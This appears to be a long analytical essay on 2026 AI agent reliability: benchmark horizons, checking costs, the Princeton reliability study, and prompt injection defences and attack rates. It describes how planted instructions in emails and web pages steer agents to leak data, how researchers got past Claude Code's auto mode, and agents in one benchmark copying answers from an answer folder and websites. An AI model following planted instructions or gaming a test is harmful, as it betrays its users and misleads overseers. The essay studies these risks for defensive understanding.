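The 50% figures are also uncertain now that agents can do most of METR's tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate was lower after METR corrected its method, a change that METR (2026) said had reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were still weaker at work that required judgment.

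The human times are also uncertain for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change their doubling time. And human time is an imperfect guide to what agents find hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

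The biggest objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from general benchmark scores, he put the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. His central estimates imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

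Part of that gap may come from tasks that no agent could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describe work that people actually wanted done. A single horizon also can't describe how agents at OpenAI perform on both research and coding. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

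### The price of checking

An unreliable agent can still be useful if a person can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes an employee 30 minutes, and an agent gets it right 90% of the time. The employee checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. If a check takes 5 minutes, the employee spends an average of 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 minutes per task, a saving of 22 minutes. If a check takes 25 minutes, the average rises to 28 minutes and the saving falls to 2.

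The time saved per task is the success rate times the length of the task, minus the time spent checking. With five-minute checks, even the agent that succeeds 36% of the time saves nearly six minutes per task. With 25-minute checks, an agent needs a success rate above 83% to save any time. Improving the checking process can therefore save more time than improving the model.

Retrying after each failure gets expensive on long tasks. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive cost model, compares an agent's cost per success with the cost of a human, which grows in proportion to task length. If the hazard is constant, an agent needs an average of two attempts for a task as long as its half-life, four for a task twice as long and eight for one three times as long. Each attempt also costs more on a longer task.

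When an agent's work isn't checked, the acceptable failure rate depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose an agent saves $25 on every task and each failure costs $500. It breaks even at a failure rate of 25/500, or 5%. At 2% it gains $15 a task, and at 10% it loses $25. If a failure costs $10,000, the break-even rate drops to 0.25%. Assuming a constant hazard, an agent with an eight-hour horizon could meet the 5% limit on tasks of up to about 35 minutes, but the 0.25% limit only on tasks of less than two minutes.

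Breaking even isn't enough to justify removing the person, though. The $25 saving on a 30-minute task assumes that the employee costs $60 an hour and the agent $5 a run. At those rates, a five-minute check costs $5, and redoing a failed task costs $30, compared with $500 for an undetected failure. Checking is therefore cheaper whenever the agent fails more than about 1.1% of the time. At a failure rate of 3%, the company makes money without checks, but it makes more with them. This assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses a fifth of them and the agent fails 10% of the time, the missed failures cost an average of $10 a task.

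This arithmetic can explain how an agent can do well in a demonstration and still make a poor product, but it can't show that this is what held agents back. That depends on the real values of p and r and on what checks and failures cost, and all the dollar figures here are invented. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% is enough to turn a 20-step task from one that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A few trial runs aren't enough to tell whether an agent is reliable. An agent that fails a quarter of its tasks still has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row, and a company that wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% needs about 300 successes without a failure.

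## Controlled tests of reliability

To replace invented success rates with measured ones, researchers have to give an agent the same task several times and count its successes. Yao and colleagues did this in 2024, when they introduced pass^k along with τ-bench. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and software then compares the company's database with the state it should be in, so an agent gets no credit for reporting a refund it never made. According to Gupta's summary of their result, an agent that solved 60% of the tasks on one attempt might solve only 25% when it had to succeed every time.

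Repeating a task shows how much an agent varies by chance, but not how it handles customers' typos or payment service timeouts. It also doesn't show how sure the agent is, which a manager would like to know when deciding which refunds to check. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested all of this.

### How the Princeton study worked

The draft the group published in February 2026 covered 14 models, according to *New Paper*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post that announced it. The final version, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores in detail.

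Each model worked on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files such as spreadsheets. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The second comes from the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings, cancels flights and issues refunds under a written policy.

Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in 2025, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. A few answer keys, for example, required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks. Faulty tasks like these can make an agent look worse than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 sound ones, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google.

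Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under ordinary conditions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from technical causes, such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the provider's servers are. They then ran the tasks again with five different wordings, with tool failures, and with data in unfamiliar formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

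The group also had to stop agents from cheating on GAIA. According to Princeton University, agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host them. The final version blocks access to both. It also fixes a problem with missing software that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. Some correct answers in the earlier results may therefore have been copied, and some failures did not reflect the agents' ability.

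### Same task, different outcome

The study's score for outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

The February draft used a different formula, which gave very different results for five runs:

| Successful runs out of five | Corrected score | Score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 0 |

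Four readers independently spotted the mistake. Princeton University's *Methodology* page explained in March 2026 that the old formula divided the variance of the results by p(1 − p) and subtracted the answer from 1. But the group had calculated the variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs, a standard adjustment for estimating a population's variance from a small sample. With five runs, this made the ratio 5/4 whenever the results differed at all, giving a score of −1/4, which the software replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

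The old scores on the airline tasks ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. The corrected scores, averaged over both sets of tasks, range from 0.55 to 0.87, so agents are more consistent than the draft suggested.

Even the corrected formula gives agents too high a score on average when there are few runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task. In five runs, it has a 2 in 32 chance of getting the same result every time, a 10 in 32 chance of a four-to-one split and a 20 in 32 chance of a three-to-two split. Its average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32 = 0.2, although with unlimited runs it would score 0.

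With three runs, the same agent would average 0.33, and the final airline scores seem to come from three runs per task. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3%, which matches 47 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to 60.3%.

When each task is run five times, an agent with a score of C gives different results in (1 − C) × 5/8 of the pairs of runs on the same task. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, a score of 0.60, so two of its runs on a task would differ about a quarter of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released a month later, scored 0.84, so two of its runs would differ about a tenth of the time.

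Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, also scored 0.84 for consistency on GAIA. It got only 12.9% of the answers right, so it was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows the same pattern, with an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has improved little. OpenAI's results on GAIA fit that conclusion well. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions, up from 33.2% for GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only 0.02 higher. Outcome consistency improved more between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rising from 0.73 to 0.83 on GAIA and from 0.66 to 0.79 on the airline tasks.

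The group also compared the steps agents took in successful runs. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their sequence. The order matters in some jobs, such as handling refunds, where checking eligibility is useless after the refund has been paid. Reading two websites in the opposite order probably does no harm. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can solve a problem in more ways.

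### Rephrased requests and broken tools

To test robustness to wording, the Princeton group had GPT-4o rewrite each task the way a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One question about the population of Paris became a fragment ending "latest census pls". The score is accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.86 on GAIA, so the rewording cut its accuracy from 76% to about 66%.

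Scores for rewording, averaged over both sets of tasks, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models lost much more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, the same misreading can start a completely different search.

The rewrites themselves may cause some of the loss. In one of the group's examples, a traveller with three checked bags becomes one with "a few bags with me", three in total, which a human clerk might also book differently. That example comes from a stronger rewriting style than the one used for the main results, but the only filter the group describes for bad rewrites removed formatting debris and very short texts.

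Gupta found a similar weakness in ReliabilityBench, a test with simulated calendars, travel bookings, customer support and online shopping. Gupta changed the wording of requests, added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves partway through. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160).

Some of Gupta's other conclusions have much weaker support. The benchmark used only 20 tasks, each run twice under each set of conditions. Gupta reports that a simple agent coped better with changed wording than one that reflected on its mistakes, but the difference was 72 successes against 69, out of 80 runs each. Gupta also writes that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gap in the breakdown by type of task is between 87.5% for one run and 75% for two in a row.

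Tool failures had little effect on most models in the Princeton study. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%.

These high scores are less reassuring than they look. The group's software injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but according to the pseudocode in the paper, it retried each failed call up to three times before reporting an error to the agent. The retries succeeded 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so the agent would see an error on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. Gupta passed errors straight to the agent, and success rates fell by 7.5 percentage points for the simple agent and 10 for the reflective one. The models in that test were older, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the harsher conditions.

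Format changes also caused little trouble. In one, the airline's software started giving a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" and renamed the field that contained it. The Princeton group warns that it tried only some of the changes that happen in practice, and did not test moving a whole database or service to a new version.

### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An erratic agent would be much less of a problem if it could flag its own doubtful cases, because a shop could send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest. Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability in two ways, using the agents' confidence ratings.

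Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

Calibration has improved, especially in Anthropic's models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence matched its results particularly well, while the later Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On the airline tasks, every model was overconfident.

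Results are worse for discrimination, which the shop needs for sorting its refunds. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on the airline tasks. For most models, handing over the airline cases they were least confident about would have worked no better than handing over cases at random. Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

The group combines calibration and discrimination in a Brier score. For each task, it squares the difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score is 1 minus the average of these squares. At 90% confidence, the penalty for a task is 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

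An agent that ignored the task and always reported its average accuracy of 80% would get a Brier score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was 80% accurate across both sets of tasks, scored 0.81, so the shop would learn more from knowing its average accuracy than from asking it how it did.

GPT-5.5 did better. On GAIA, the agent scored 0.80, while a fixed label would score 0.77, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. On the airline tasks, the two scores are about equal.

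Better confidence ratings may be possible. The researchers asked each agent for a number because companies that use these models through a standard API can't inspect their internal workings. A separate model that reads the whole transcript might produce better ratings, at extra cost.

### Broken rules

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether the agent had failed to verify the customer's identity, made changes without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, or let a customer persuade it to break the policy. An agent can skip the identity check and still leave the database correct if the caller is the real customer.

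Newer models broke rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, GPT-5.2 in 5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 3%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models.

The safety score also accounts for severity. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Claude 3 Haiku had violations in 64% of runs, with an average severity of 0.70, so it scored 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.55.

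Two problems make these numbers less useful to an airline. First, the judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the group leaves checking its verdicts against human ones to future work. The model may miss violations or report ones that didn't happen. Second, there were few runs. If the newest models were judged on 78 runs each, 3% is two runs, far too few to estimate how bad a typical violation is. An agent with no serious violations in 78 independent runs could still commit one in nearly 4% of cases, and repeated runs of 26 tasks provide less evidence than runs of 78 different tasks would.

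### How much did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Predictability is the Brier score, while consistency also covers the agent's steps and its use of resources. Here are the results for six of the models, averaged over GAIA and the airline tasks:

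| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
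| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The group describes this as a small improvement over 24 months. Gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because the airline tasks give an agent fewer ways to fail.

The gains in reliability look "small" partly because of the scale. Claude 3 Haiku failed five tasks out of six and broke rules in most of its airline runs, yet it scored 0.69 for reliability, which left little room for later models to score higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell short of a perfect reliability score by about half as much as Haiku, and its failure rate was about a quarter of Haiku's. Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, but it's a stretch to say that it hardly improved.

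A bigger concern is that about four-fifths of the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 came from predictability, and the Brier score can rise without any gain in self-knowledge. If an agent always claimed 90% confidence and its accuracy went from 17% to 80%, its Brier score would go from 0.33 to 0.83 simply because it was right more often. That is a bigger rise than the one from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some models did learn to judge themselves better, as Opus 4.5's results show, but the overall trend is weak evidence of this.

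Coding agents spread widely in 2025, yet by the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 was no more consistent overall than Claude 3 Haiku had been two years earlier. These facts cast some doubt on the idea that unreliability kept agents out of production. If erratic behaviour was the main obstacle, something other than greater overall consistency must have removed it. Higher accuracy is an obvious candidate. People may also have found jobs in which they could easily catch an agent's mistakes. Alternatively, agents may have become more consistent at programming than at this study's two sets of tasks, neither of which involves work on a real software project.

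### Will better models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability should be measured separately rather than assumed to follow from capability, because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

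Under the consistency formula, an agent needs near-perfect average accuracy to guarantee high outcome consistency. With many runs, the lowest possible consistency for an agent with average accuracy a is (2a − 1)², which occurs when every task has the same chance of success.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

At 80%, roughly the highest score in the study, accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99%, an agent has hardly any room for erratic results, so the objection gets stronger as agents improve. But an agent that is highly accurate on carefully worded tasks may not cope with a customer's typos, and one that fails once in a hundred tasks may still fail disastrously.

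Accuracy also depends on how hard the work is, and companies tend to give better agents harder jobs. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports a test of 18 leading models on about 1,000 business tasks, in which the best model reliably completed about half. Toloka, the data company that ran the test, uses the article to promote its own model ranking, so it had an interest in a striking result.

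Toloka found that models mostly failed the same tasks each time, that different models failed the same ones, and that they didn't detect their failures. The Princeton figures fit this pattern reasonably well. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same chance of success on every GAIA question, two runs would disagree about 33% of the time, but they disagreed about 10%. For GPT-5.5, the expected rate was 47% and the actual rate was 25%, so chance had a larger effect on its results.

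Stable failures are easier to hand over to people, but a second model checking the first may miss them because it may misunderstand the task in the same way. Running the agent several times and taking the most common answer won't help.

It isn't clear how far the models of late 2026 have closed the gap. In late November, the newest model on Princeton University's tracker was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. The Princeton group reported that the models it had added since January were much more accurate than their predecessors, but that reliability had improved far less. Sadon and colleagues tested newer models in October and found that every one made at least one false claim, but they did not measure consistency.

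### What the tests leave out

Engineers normally define reliability as the chance that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't produce such a number for agents. It would require an agreed definition of failure and a fixed description of the work and conditions, and an agent that reads arbitrary websites and messages has neither. A shop can use the researchers' scores to compare two agents, but not to predict how many refunds an agent will wrongly issue next month.

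The tasks are also short. Agents had at most ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for an airline request, while some deployed agents work for hours and build on their own earlier results. The group didn't test what happens when errors accumulate in an agent's notes, or when an agent builds on another agent's mistake. It also left out text written to mislead an agent.

Other omissions could make deployed agents look worse than they are. The group used one scaffold for each set of tasks and plans to try established products such as Claude Code later. A company can design a scaffold to protect its own weak points. For instance, if the payment tool refuses any refund above the authorised amount, an agent that is inconsistent about the sum won't cost the shop money. The zero temperature setting could have the opposite effect, because companies may need a higher setting to get the best accuracy,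 which would make their agents less consistent.

Finally, nobody in the experiments checked the agents' work before it took effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite imperfect reliability. That is plausible, but their experiments can't test it because they didn't measure how many mistakes a reviewer would have caught or how long the review would have taken.

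## Agents that read untrusted text

The Princeton group did not test how agents respond to text written to mislead them. An agent that browses the web or reads its user's email will eventually encounter such text, and this was one of Willison's main reasons for doubting that agents would become widely used.

Willison's argument starts from the tendency of language models to treat what they read as true. In December 2024 he pointed to Google Search, which had just described "Encanto 2", a film that doesn't exist. Google's software had summarised a fan fiction wiki page where somebody had imagined a sequel. Nobody had set out to fool Google, and the only harm was a wrong answer.

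The same mistake does more harm when software acts on it. Willison asked how good a travel agent could be if it can't tell truth from fiction. To book a trip, it has to read hotel websites, reviews and messages from airlines, all written by other people. A page that is out of date or written to deceive the agent could lead it to book the wrong hotel. The user can't keep the agent away from other people's writing, because it needs that writing to find a hotel.

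A few days later, in *AI's next leap requires intimate access to your digital life*, Willison (2025) repeated his comment to the *Washington Post* that language models are "inherently gullible". He had begun to suspect that the popular idea of an agent depended on artificial general intelligence, because making a model resistant to gullibility seemed so hard.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, it may forward those messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

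Prompt injection works because the user's request, the company's rules and every tool result reach the model as one long text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

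Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its maker forbids. A developer who confuses the two may think the worst outcome is embarrassment for the model's maker, when the victim of prompt injection is usually the agent's own user.

### An adversary looks for the failing case

A company can budget for ordinary errors, which happen at some average rate. That rate doesn't apply to an attacker, who tries different wordings until one works and then uses that one repeatedly.

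An attacker needs only one success in k attempts (pass@k, in the terms used earlier), while the defender needs to succeed in all k. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, at least one of 100 independent attempts will get through about 63% of the time. Products that filter out attacks typically claim to stop 95% of them. Willison therefore calls 95% a failing grade in security, and he has said the same of 99%.

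VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. If every test scenario had carried the same 17.8% risk, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others, and an attacker would concentrate on those.

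*The Economist* suggested in September 2025 that AI engineers should copy Victorian bridge builders, who allowed for unreliable iron by making everything stronger than necessary. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, mostly agreed, except about security. Extra strength protects a bridge against random flaws in the iron, but an attacker will search a system for any flaw that remains.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

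Willison's own remedy is to limit what a deceived agent can do. He warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent find the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but makes the agent less useful. For a travel assistant, the costs might look like this:

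| Part removed | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Compare flights and hotels on the web | Checking dates against a calendar, paying with a saved card |
| Untrusted text | Work from the user's own notes and records | Reading websites and incoming email |
| A way to send data out | Read everything and draft an itinerary | Making the booking, writing to the hotel |

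Willison thinks the route by which data could reach an attacker is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it began offering widely in June 2026. The setting uses fixed rules, instead of another model's judgement, to restrict network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone and that users would give up some functionality. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings did not provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

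Finding every way an agent can leak data is hard, because even loading an image can send information to somebody else's server. Willison has collected reports of such gaps in agents from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, Notion and Anthropic. In July 2026 he described one in Claude's chat product, which was supposed to open only web addresses that came from the user or a search. A researcher got around the restriction and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap.

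The three-part rule covers data theft, but a shop faces other risks. A refund agent that acts on a false message can pay the wrong person without leaking any data. OpenAI also warns that planted text can make ChatGPT's answers wrong even in Lockdown Mode.

### What the laboratories have measured

Models have become much harder to deceive. The best common measure is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which ran public competitions in which people attacked leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan built the benchmark from the most widely effective attacks, and it covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

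Anthropic and OpenAI published these results in September 2026, OpenAI's in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

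The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks and different safeguards, so small differences between their scores mean little. The scores also depend on how new the attacks are. In July The Decoder reported a score of 2.0% for Opus 5. By September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the same model's score was 4.8%.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so about one attack in 480 still succeeded. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training too, so the models may resist it better than they would an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, about the earlier models, that these percentages are not the odds of a real breach.

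Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that learns from its failures, and gives it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. One version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. The model was the same in both tests, so the first rate was low mainly because the attacker was weaker.

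A separate safeguard that scans tool results for planted instructions cut the newer attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21%, but at least one attempt still worked in every scenario. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt.

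The newer attacker also succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but only on requests that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered. A separate safeguard, meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, had redirected about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. A company that tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed this weakness in its product.

In Claude Code's auto mode, software reviews each tool call and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar reviewer.

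If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But repeated attempts at one scenario probably tend to end the same way. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, since only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded without it. Trajectory Labs also used attacks designed for an older model, Opus 4.7.

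Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode in three or four out of five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. But in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction.

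Neither company claims to have solved the problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete solution, The Decoder reported. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How products changed

The simplest protection is to make the agent ask before it acts. OpenAI gives its agents written rules about when to stop for approval, for example before a purchase. It tested the rules on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where an agent could make mistakes even without an attacker. The rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. They cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3% but did not reduce its data leaks.

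Approval works only if people read what they approve, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have taken more care with their own files than in a test environment, but Willison found the comparison convincing. He also noted that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

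Other protections don't require anyone to pay attention. Some coding agents run on the vendor's servers, isolated from the programmer's computer. Willison reported that when OpenAI added internet access to its online version of Codex in June 2025, it left the feature off by default. Users who turned it on could restrict it to a list of approved sites and to requests that read data without submitting any.

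Users can also give an agent a limited account, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. In November 2025, after researchers stole passwords through Antigravity, Google's programming tool, Willison advised giving coding agents access only to test accounts with strict spending limits. Google had released Antigravity even though it already listed data theft through prompt injection among the product's "known issues" and said it was working on a fix.

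### Did gullibility hold agents back?

Browser agents fit Willison's argument best because they read pages that anyone could have written, often while logged in to their user's accounts. Anthropic first released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview, and reported better resistance to attacks when it launched a later version. In December 2025, Fortune still reported doubts that the advantages of AI browsers justified the risk. OpenAI warned that month that the threat to its Atlas browser was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

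Coding agents don't fit this explanation well, because they spread in 2025 although nobody had solved the gullibility problem. Personal agents followed, beginning with OpenClaw, an assistant that people connect to their messages. It was already popular in early 2026.

One explanation is that the risk was manageable. A coding agent in an isolated environment gives attackers little to steal, and vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws that researchers reported. Coding may also have been safer than browsing. The attack that often succeeded when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. However, the later results for Opus 5 suggest that a better attacker might have succeeded. The feared losses had also not occurred by September 2025, when Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

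Rehberger offers a less comfortable explanation, the normalization of deviance in AI. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA's engineers had known for years about a faulty seal on the space shuttle, but after many successful launches the organisation stopped taking the danger seriously. Rehberger thinks that people who use insecure agents without coming to harm are becoming complacent in the same way. Willison admitted that he ran coding agents without confirmations "all the time", and that having come to no harm so far was itself the problem. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm.

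The lack of a disaster doesn't prove safety, since the space shuttle also flew safely many times before *Challenger*. A better test is whether people relaxed because they had evidence of safety, and many relaxed without it. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and programmers were doing this well before the company published its results for auto mode in August 2026. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where skipping the checks is reasonable, but Anthropic's figure doesn't count them separately.

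So habit and isolation probably each explain part of the spread of coding agents. Neither helps much with the travel agent in Willison's original example, which has to read strangers' web pages, know its user's details and be able to spend money, all at the same time. For agents like that, gullibility is still a good explanation of the early caution.

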